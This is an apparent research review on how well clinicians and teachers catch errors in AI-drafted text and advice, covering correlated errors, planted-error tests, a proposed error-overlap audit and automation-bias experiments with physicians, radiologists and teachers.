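Paying reviewers for accuracy gets more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each finished draft that is correct. If the share of drafts that start out wrong falls from 10% to 0.1%, careful checking can change the result for at most one draft in a thousand instead of one in ten, so the bonus has to be 100 times as large to justify the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary payment grows without limit under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work, though it may grow more slowly than in this example. They propose planting errors and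 paying reviewers for finding them. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* suggests using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know where to look. Teachers seldom earn a bonus for each draft, but they too have to decide whether to spend another ten minutes on one that is probably fine.

### When a second check helps

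Suppose 100 drafts contain errors and each of two reviewers catches a third of these drafts. If the reviewers catch them independently, the second catches about a third of the 67 that the first missed, which leaves about 44. If both miss the same 67, the second review catches no additional drafts.

Reviewers' errors are usually partly shared, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosing cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% expected if their errors had been independent. Voting fails when most people miss the same thing. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more judgments usually reduced misses, but not in one condition with rare targets, where individuals already missed more than half of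 them.

A school could hold back any draft that either of its two reviewers objects to, instead of having them vote. This catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound drafts by mistake, the school will hold back 19% of those drafts.

A person and an LLM may work better together than two people, because they fail for different reasons, as when doctors get tired or LLMs invent references. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that when an LLM failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the LLM. A second LLM may be a less useful check than a person, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially models that are accurate or come from the same developer.

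Human reviewers can also fail on the same cases as an LLM. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases. Working alone, the model got 36 right, including 13 that most physicians in both groups got wrong. Most physicians in both groups also got wrong the four cases that the model missed. Most of them would therefore have struggled to correct any of the model's errors, although the model could have corrected many of theirs. Four cases are too few to generalize from, but they show why a hospital can't assume that its doctors will catch the AI's errors.

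### A proposed audit of shared errors

Hospitals could measure this overlap before they adopt a tool. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (October 2026), Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose an audit to do this. They illustrate it with invented data and have not carried it out.

In the audit, clinicians first record a diagnosis and a plan for each case without AI. The hospital then runs the LLM on the same information and scores both against a reference standard that it chose in advance. The example has 1,000 cases:

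| | LLM right | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 95 cases and the LLM in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15, which is 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool when this ratio is above 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm. The LLM also has to be accurate enough on its own.

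The ratio may make the tool in the example look worse than it is. The clinicians were right in 60 of the 75 cases that the LLM got wrong (80%), compared with about 90% if their errors had been independent of the LLM's. They could still catch most of the LLM's errors if seeing its answer first did not change their judgment.

Seeing another answer first can change an LLM's output. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed an AI system to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answer first, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis in the prompt should therefore not treat the AI's agreement as a second opinion. Because doctors may defer to AI in the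 same way, Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the tool.

The audit is one part of a plan that covers the tool from purchase onward. When buying the tool, the hospital requires evidence of how it fails, access to its logs and the right to test it. If the tool passes the audit, clinicians record their own judgment in every case before they see the AI's output, and an independent second clinician reviews any case where the two differ. Reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs, such as an unsupported citation or a rare disease, instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. The hospital also repeats the error count on samples from everyday practice, because a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors shift toward cases that clinicians also get wrong. Named staff can pause the tool and must order a new audit after any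 major update.

The number of cases needed is a serious obstacle. At the error rates in the example, a tool whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass the 1.2 test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases. A school would also struggle to define the right answer, since several reading goals might suit the same pupil. Recording a judgment first is practical for a diagnosis, but for a discharge summary it could mean writing the whole document twice.

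### When AI advice does more good than harm

Researchers can measure the effect of a recommendation by asking for a person's answer before and after the AI gives its own. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Ideally both would be 100%. Together they give the net effect of the advice:

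net gain = (cases where only the AI was right × relative AI reliance) − (cases where only the person was right × (1 − relative self-reliance))

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 736 decisions about dermatology questions. The AI alone was right in 171, and the physicians switched to its answer in 110 of those (64.3%). The physicians alone were right in 48, and they kept their answer in 31 (64.6%) and abandoned it in 17. The formula gives a net gain of 110 − 17, or 93 right answers. The actual gain was 87, because physicians also abandoned six right answers outside those 48 cases, presumably where the AI had agreed with them.

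If the physicians had accepted every AI answer, they would have gained 171 right answers and lost 48, for a net gain of 123. That is more than they gained by using their own judgment, but they would have caught none of the AI's errors. The result depends heavily on how good the AI is. If the two numbers had been swapped and the physicians had behaved as they actually did, the advice would have left them with about 30 fewer right answers.

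These measures are harder to apply to a drafted profile or note. A teacher who receives a finished profile usually hasn't written her own version first, so nobody can tell what she would have written without the AI.

### The cost of checking, and why links do not reveal omissions

Radiologists have gained more from AI in trials than doctors working on open-ended diagnoses, and Sánchez suggests the reason may be that radiologists can check AI's output more easily. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that AI flags on a mammogram, whereas checking a diagnosis that AI proposes takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

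The effort needed to check a claim can vary just as much within one draft. A teacher can check Nora's reading rate against her file in seconds. Checking whether she has a difficulty with attention might mean reviewing her hearing tests, observing her in class and talking to her parents, which is much of the work of assessing her. A teacher who is short of time will probably correct the reading rate but accept the explanation about attention.

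Checking also limits how much time AI can save. If a teacher needs an hour to write a profile by hand, or five minutes to prompt the AI and 25 to check its draft, using AI can at most double the teacher's speed, however good the AI is. Lijo calculates that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, review time alone limited the possible speedup with GPT-5 to 3.6 times. In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find also improves the finished work, while making the AI more accurate often does not. If an error took two and a half minutes to find instead of five, about half as many errors would get through.

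Links to sources are a common way to make checking easier. If a drafting tool linked Nora's reading rate to the relevant page of her file, her teacher could spot the wrong number at once. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*, consider links a good defense against false statements, though an imperfect one because many users do not follow them. But links would not help her teacher notice that the draft omits Nora's hearing loss, because a link has to be attached to a statement.

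Many clinical tools first search a long record for relevant passages and give the LLM only those. An omission like this can therefore arise in two ways, because the search may miss the hearing test, or the LLM may receive it and leave it out. If the search missed it, asking the LLM to check its own draft won't help, because the LLM never received the test. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the only complete check for omissions is to read the full record, which takes up the time the tool was meant to save. A checklist is quicker, but it finds only the omissions its author thought of.

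Clinicians may not be looking for omissions. In interviews Roberts and colleagues had conducted for another study, all eight clinicians raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer mentioned them. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only between a quarter and a third of each.

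## Tests of whether reviewers find the errors in AI drafts

The estimate that physicians catch between a quarter and a third of errors comes from a 2025 study in which Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and had physicians review them. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians worked without the source document, so they could use their medical knowledge to spot a doubtful statement but could not check it against that document.

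The same paper lists every published study that could be found measuring how well people detect errors in clinical text. There are only four, and two of them did not use AI drafts. Most of what researchers know about how often reviewers catch errors therefore comes from related tasks, such as proofreading radiology reports.

### AI summaries with the source at hand

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how well clinicians find omissions in AI summaries when they have the source. Three clinicians compared summaries with the doctor–patient conversations or hospital records behind them, highlighted important content that was missing, and then edited the summaries. The study mainly tested software that flags likely omissions, but the clinicians worked without it in 38 of the 75 reviews. In those 38 reviews, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average and took 11.4 minutes per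 summary. At that rate, a doctor checking 20 notes a day would spend 3.8 hours on them and still miss about half of the omissions.

The summarizing model made these omissions itself, and a second model, GPT-5, identified them by looking for important source sentences that the summary did not cover. By this standard, the summary of a typical 115-sentence hospital record had about 56 omissions, far more than most reviewers would think worth restoring. Clinicians also disagree about what is important. When two of them labeled a sample of documents separately, their lists of omissions had an overlap score of 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for conversations, where 1 would mean identical lists. Their overlap with GPT-5's list was slightly lower. So a reviewer who found every omission she considered important would still have scored below 100%.

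The clinicians, however, had the whole source and instructions to look for missing content, so *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound. With only three clinicians, the true figure could be well above or below half.

### Errors planted in text that people wrote

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested two doctors on 569 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. The error could be a wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or cause of infection. Some texts came from medical exam questions, with a wrong answer written into the case. Others were real hospital notes in which medical students had replaced a term with a similar but incorrect one. The doctors had no source to consult, but every error planted in a hospital note had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

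One doctor correctly judged whether a text contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the other 71.6%. These figures include the error-free texts that the doctors rightly passed, so they don't measure the share of errors caught. In the full set of test texts, 51.3% contained an error. If the same was true of the 569 texts the doctors judged, the first doctor could have reached 79.6% by catching 60% of the errors with no false alarms, or by catching all of them and wrongly flagging 42% of the error-free texts.

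The doctors also had to identify the faulty sentence, and on that measure they were right 65.9% and 66.8% of the time. The first doctor's score fell more because, in about 14% of the texts, this doctor correctly reported an error but chose the wrong sentence. In a clinic, that doctor would have rewritten a correct sentence and signed the note with the error still in it. A study that counts only whether reviewers object to a faulty draft will therefore overstate how well they find errors.

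Radiologists have taken more tests of this kind than other clinicians. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 radiologists in China proofread 100 reports, half of which contained one or two planted errors. The radiologists each caught between 36% and 94% of the 64 errors, averaging about 65%. Senior radiologists caught about 81%, attending radiologists (qualified specialists with less seniority) about 68%, and residents (still in training) about 45%.

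The radiologists also caught some types of error more often than others. They caught about 73% of the errors that swapped left and right or a similar pair of positions, but only about 55% of a mixed group that included wrong dates and units. On average they caught 61.8% of omissions, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Many of these omissions left evidence in the report itself. In one example from the study, thickened sinus linings and fluid appear in the findings section but are missing from the conclusion, which describes the scan as normal.

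Other radiology tests have produced higher and lower detection rates. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of planted errors and less senior ones caught 80.0%. Shen and colleagues cite another test on head scan reports in which readers caught 33% to 69% of factual errors.

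False alarms were much less common than misses. Each of the 12 radiologists wrongly flagged something in two to eight of the 100 reports. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports with up to seven planted errors, without knowing which reports contained errors. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they marked only three errors and considered none of them clinically significant. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they marked an average of 4.2, so they caught at most 84% of the planted errors.

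### Dictated notes before and after review

Review can still remove many errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 speech-recognition notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction that *For the record* credits to human review. An error counted as significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note.

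Two groups reviewed each note. Professional transcriptionists edited the software's text, which reduced the number of significant errors from 468 to 41 (91%), and sent it back to the physician. The physicians then reviewed and signed the notes, which reduced the errors from 41 to 21 (about half). The share of notes with a significant error was 14.7% after the transcriptionists' edits and 7.8% after the physicians signed.

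The second reduction is more relevant to AI scribes, because doctors who use one usually have no transcriptionist to edit the draft first. It may somewhat overstate how many errors those doctors would catch, because the physicians here had dictated the notes and knew what they had meant to say. They seem to have concentrated on the significant errors, removing 49% of them but only 29% of all the remaining errors. These percentages are rough, though, because there were only 41 significant errors to find.

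Some physicians apparently did not read their notes closely. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still had such blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

The study is now dated. Its software made more than seven errors in every 100 words, and some were obvious nonsense. In one note, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated". A modern LLM seldom produces a sentence so plainly out of place. Its errors are more like another one in the study, where the software replaced the drug Rapamune with verapamil at the same dose of 4 milligrams. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% shows that two rounds of editing can clean up very rough text, but one busy doctor may not do as well with a fluent draft that contains a few plausible errors.

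### Why the catch rates differ

| Reviewers and text | What they could check it against | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians reading AI-drafted patient messages (Biro and colleagues) | No source document | About 25% to 33% |
| Physicians signing their own dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Their knowledge of the case | About half of the significant errors that transcriptionists had left |
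| Three clinicians reading AI summaries (Bedi and colleagues) | The full source | 50.4% of omissions |
| Twelve radiologists reading reports by other radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Other parts of the same report | About 65% overall, 61.8% of omissions |

Reviewers without a source had the lowest catch rate, as one would expect. A teacher could not have known that Leo's baseline of 60 words a minute was false without opening his file. But access to the source doesn't fully explain the differences. The clinicians who had the full source caught a smaller share of omissions than the radiologists did. This may be because a radiologist can compare a conclusion with findings a few lines above it, whereas a clinician with a hospital record has to search more than a hundred sentences for something the summary doesn't mention.

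**Omissions were not much harder to catch than other errors in the two tests that allow a comparison.** Biro's physicians caught both kinds at about the same rate, and the 12 radiologists caught 61.8% of omissions against about 65% of all errors. This is surprising, since *For the record* argues that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognize an absence. The designs of the tests may explain the result. Without a source, a physician needs medical knowledge both to doubt a false statement and to notice a missing warning. In the radiology reports, the missing finding often appeared elsewhere on the page. Nora's hearing loss is a harder case, because nothing in her draft hints at it and general knowledge of fourth graders would not suggest it. To find out how much harder such omissions are to catch, researchers would have to give the same reviewers a full source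 and drafts with both kinds of error.

Reviewers probably catch more errors when they are told to expect them. The doctors in *MEDEC*, the radiologists in China and the clinicians in *CARE* all knew they were looking for mistakes. The physicians in the dictation study were doing their ordinary work, and some signed notes with visible blanks. None of these studies compared warned with unwarned reviewers. Some support comes from the mammogram experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which radiologists missed fewer cancers in a test session than in normal work, though cancers were also far more common in the session.

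Time pressure is the hardest influence to judge because no test in the table varied the time allowed, and comparing different tests does not isolate its effect. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds per report in the test by Gertz and colleagues and 109 seconds in the Chinese study, but the radiologists in the quicker test caught more errors, presumably because the reports or the planted errors were easier. More time would probably help a given reviewer with a given draft, but these tests cannot show by how much.

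The gap between senior radiologists and residents is better evidence, because both groups read the same kind of report and looked for the same errors. It suggests that a hospital where the most junior staff do the checking will catch far fewer errors than expected from a test of senior doctors.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

The main advantage of planting errors is that researchers know about the ones reviewers miss. In a study of natural errors, researchers first have to find the errors themselves, and even careful researchers miss some. Zhou and colleagues had two people compare the dictated notes with accurate transcripts of the recordings. In a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had marked, though most of the disagreements were over minor wording. Errors that no researcher finds are left out of the calculation, which makes the reviewers' catch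 rate look too high. Planting also lets researchers give many reviewers the same errors, choose how serious those errors are, and include sound drafts to measure false alarms.

An error that researchers consider serious may not matter to the reviewer. *RadMatch* planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant, yet the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. An extra finding in a report is often harmless. If a study counts harmless errors, a doctor who sensibly ignores them will appear to have missed them, and the catch rate will be too low.

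The mix of planted errors can also be unrealistic. Of the 64 errors that Shen and colleagues planted, 28% were confusions of position and 19% were omissions. They then ran an AI checker on 800 ordinary reports, and experts confirmed 117 of the errors it flagged. Only 5% of those involved the wrong side, while 48% were omissions. These shares are approximate because the checker may have missed other kinds of error, but the planted set clearly contained too many of the errors that radiologists catch most easily. The test by Ben Abacha and colleagues has no omissions, yet omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in three audits of clinical notes cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

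Researchers can plant only the errors they think of. In an audit of three commercial scribes, two wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. Swapping drug names or deleting sentences would not have produced this error. Natural errors also occur together, and one can hide another, as in Nora's profile. Most planted-error tests put only one or two errors in each text, so they provide little evidence of how reviewers cope with such combinations.

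Even the texts that a test treats as sound may contain errors. *LLM Judges* used AI models to audit 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of medical conversations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of about 11 differences per note in one collection and seven in the other. The audit was strict, and a concise note can reasonably leave things out. Still, if researchers plant one error in such a note and a reviewer flags a different, genuine error instead, the researchers may record both a miss and a false alarm, even though the reviewer's objection was correct.

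Tests also usually contain a larger share of faulty texts than reviewers see in practice. About half the texts in *MEDEC* and the Chinese radiology test had errors, compared with about 15% of the 800 ordinary reports and 31% of the 565 notes in the audit of commercial scribes. People tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so catch rates may be lower in clinics than in tests. But familiarity with the patient helps reviewers in clinics. Unlike a test reader, a doctor who has just seen a patient can remember that she is allergic to penicillin.

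Shen and colleagues did a rough check of whether planted errors are misleading. They gave new readers 100 reports from two other hospitals, half of which had failed quality control. The set contained 60 errors. An attending radiologist caught 71.7% of them and a resident caught 61.7%. With planted errors, the average attending had done slightly worse and the average resident clearly worse, so natural errors are not always harder to find than planted ones. But the hospitals' own checks had already caught the errors in these reports, so the test would not have included errors subtle enough to pass quality control.

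### The lack of tests in schools and therapy

None of these studies tested teachers, school psychologists or therapists on AI-drafted lesson materials, goals or reports. The closest evidence from education is *EduPanel*, in which experts caught fewer than half of the errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos. But each rating was a single number on a scale, and the experts did not have to consult a pupil's file or look for missing information.

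Teachers may catch a different share of errors than doctors do. A teacher who has worked with a pupil every day for months could recognize a strategy that doesn't suit him more easily than a physician could recognize a bad recommendation for a stranger. The same teacher might accept a misreading of a hearing test or psychological assessment, because interpreting those is another specialist's job. A therapist checking a session note has the advantage of having been in the room, but may have no recording to correct a faulty memory.

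A school district could run a useful test with modest resources. It could plant errors like those in Nora's and Leo's drafts in a minority of AI-drafted profiles, then give teachers the profiles and the pupils' files. The file would show whether a reading score was false or a hearing aid had been left out, but several specialists would first have to agree that a strategy was unsuitable or an inference doubtful. Some teachers could work with the file open and others from memory, and some could have five minutes per draft and others 20. The results would give the district its own catch rates and show how much the file and the extra time improved them.

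## Experiments in which practitioners receive wrong AI advice

A school psychologist who knows about Nora's hearing loss would probably suspect it first when Nora misses instructions, but she may not if she has just read that the problem "points to a difficulty with attention". Tests in which reviewers look for errors in a text can't measure this effect, because they don't record what the reviewer would have decided without the text. Other experiments can measure it by having practitioners make decisions and giving them AI advice, some of which is wrong.

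### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The physicians could ignore the recommendations and could use conventional reference sources. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

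Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

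These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, its first choice was right only about 62% of the time on the three flawed ones, a drop of nearly 29 points. The drop would be smaller if some physicians noticed an error and then distrusted the sound advice too. It was presumably larger among physicians who read the wrong recommendations.

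Qazi and colleagues show that flawed advice still misled physicians after 20 hours of training, but their trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician in it was trained. These physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the training prevented half of the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to training or no training and then give both groups flawed advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation, since all of them had AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* went on to test an extra safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

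The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may be help that the group given flawed advice missed, rather than harm from that advice. Other experiments compared wrong advice with no advice and did find harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, even when the AI gave a visual explanation of its reasoning.

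### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied what physicians do with the sources that many clinical tools now show beside each answer. In their study, 46 physicians in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital could install on its own computers. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, not planted errors, and the invitation to the study did not mention that some answers would be wrong.

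The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing the AI's answer. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were both just over 64%, which doesn't suggest blind deference, but these are averages, and the results differed widely between answers that seemed to have a supporting citation and answers that did not.

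| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant, but when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These passages must have looked more convincing than they were, since no source can truly support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can deal with the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. Similarly, a drafting tool could justify Leo's reading goal with a link to the published norms for reading growth. The link would look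 like good support, but the norms contain nothing about Leo's baseline.

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. When a physician and the AI disagreed and a citation seemed to support the AI, the AI was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Physicians who always deferred to the AI in those cases would have gained far more correct answers than they lost, which may be why the habit of deferring is hard to break.

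The 34.8% figure is uncertain because it rests on 23 decisions. If four of them had gone the other way, it would have been 52%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians judged the citations after seeing the AI's answer, and a physician who was already doubting her own answer may have read them more generously. Doubt could then explain both her judgment of the citation and her change of mind. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to test this by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that prove the point, sources that merely match the topic, sources that contradict it, and no sources at all. Their study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

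### Experience and attention in reading mammograms

Before most hospitals had access to LLMs, researchers had shown how strongly wrong advice can affect experts. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

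Radiologists at all three levels of experience did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, though the drop was smaller for those with more experience. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of mammograms with a correct suggestion and 19.8% with a wrong one. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

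These numbers probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice. A system that is right ten times in a row and then wrong on 30% of images is close to a worst case, because the early correct suggestions lead radiologists to trust it too much. The radiologists also read no mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have misread alone. Still, a drop from about 80% to 20% is hard to explain by difficult images.

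An AI system can also mislead by giving no warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a newer study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly marked a case as free of cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods. This matters for text as well, though the effect may not be the same size. If a drafting tool highlights two sentences in Nora's profile as doubtful, her teacher may skim the rest.

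Practitioners can fail to notice that an AI system is misleading them even when they see what happens to their patients. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and colleagues tested this with fictitious patients. An AI system wrongly classified each patient as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not very sensitive. Physicians then treated the patients one after another and saw who recovered, which gave them enough information to work out that the classification was meaningless, but they did not correct it. In a second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, and the physicians failed to notice that too. According to DHInsights, they did no better than the lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers. A teacher who gives Nora strategies for poor attention might likewise see no improvement and go on believing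 the explanation in the draft.

### Teachers who receive a wrong score

In the largest of these experiments, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece for an online study. Each teacher saw one pupil's work in a subject they taught, with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. The work had either four correct answers, for a fair score of 8 out of 10, or one, for a fair score of 2. The suggested score was always 5, so it was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own score.

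Working out the fair score took only simple arithmetic, yet the teachers' scores were on average between 1.4 and 1.9 points away from it.

| Suggested score | Average distance from the fair score, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair score, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, the 22% increase that Goulas and colleagues emphasize. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Overall, a wrong score misled teachers about as much when it came from a colleague as when it came from an AI system, although the AI label made things somewhat worse for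 pupils who deserved a higher mark.

The experiment had no group of teachers who graded the work without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the difference between the teachers' grades and the arithmetic was due to the suggestion. Several teachers commented that they take account of illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life when they grade, and they might have raised a 2 to a 4 whatever the suggestion was. But generosity can't explain why so many teachers gave less than 8 to a pupil who had earned 8.

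The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological literacy highly. The effect was close to zero for older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the comparison is tentative, but a school's most technologically literate teacher may not be its best reviewer of AI output.

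Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI scores stand because strictness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers answered questions about the grader's ability only after giving their own score, and in both scenarios they rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI. On average, they were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils at all. People seem able to follow advice from a source they don't much like, as we would expect from the distinction Ibrahim and colleagues draw between reliance and trust.

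The study's results may not apply directly to IEPs, because a score is a much simpler recommendation than a teaching strategy and the study excluded special education schools. The task was also easier than real grading, because the list showed teachers which answers were correct. When the right score is less obvious, teachers might follow AI more closely, or they might think harder about the score.

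*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered plan for an experiment due to end in January 2026, includes the comparison that the Greek study lacks. It randomly assigns teachers to grade with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a short rationale, and makes some suggestions wrong on purpose. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted medical exam questions by the kind of thinking each required, with help from a model that was right 95% of the time. They tended to follow its suggestions and became more accurate. But following a model that accurate is nearly always right, so the result doesn't show whether the teachers could have recognized a bad suggestion.

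The closest evidence on lesson planning is a randomized study of 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a private school chain in Turkey. One of its researchers, Sungu, told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to produce homework, lecture notes and lesson plans with very little interaction, replacing their own work with material that isn't good enough. That would be a form of over-reliance, but the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's suggestions, so the study does not measure how often teachers accept wrong ones.

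### Mistakes the physician would have made anyway

A physician who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, since some cases mislead everyone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that allows for this. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by LLMs. An AI assistant followed all 260 conversations and listed likely diagnoses. The assistant showed its list to the physician in 140 randomly chosen consultations and hid it in the other 120.

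Physicians could see the assistant's main suggestion in 140 consultations. It was wrong in 51 of these, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 (57%). In the other 120 consultations the suggestion was hidden. It was wrong in 47 of these, and physicians gave a matching diagnosis in 19 of the 47 (40%) without having seen it. Because physicians often made the same error unprompted, the difference between the two rates is a better estimate of the effect of seeing a wrong suggestion than the 57% alone. The difference was 17 points after adjustment. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 37, so the trial is compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

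The assistant helped overall. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 75% of consultations with visible AI advice, compared with 65% without it. The first diagnosis alone was right in 56% of consultations with visible advice and 51% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Consultations with visible advice took about 11% longer, an average of 364 seconds instead of 329.

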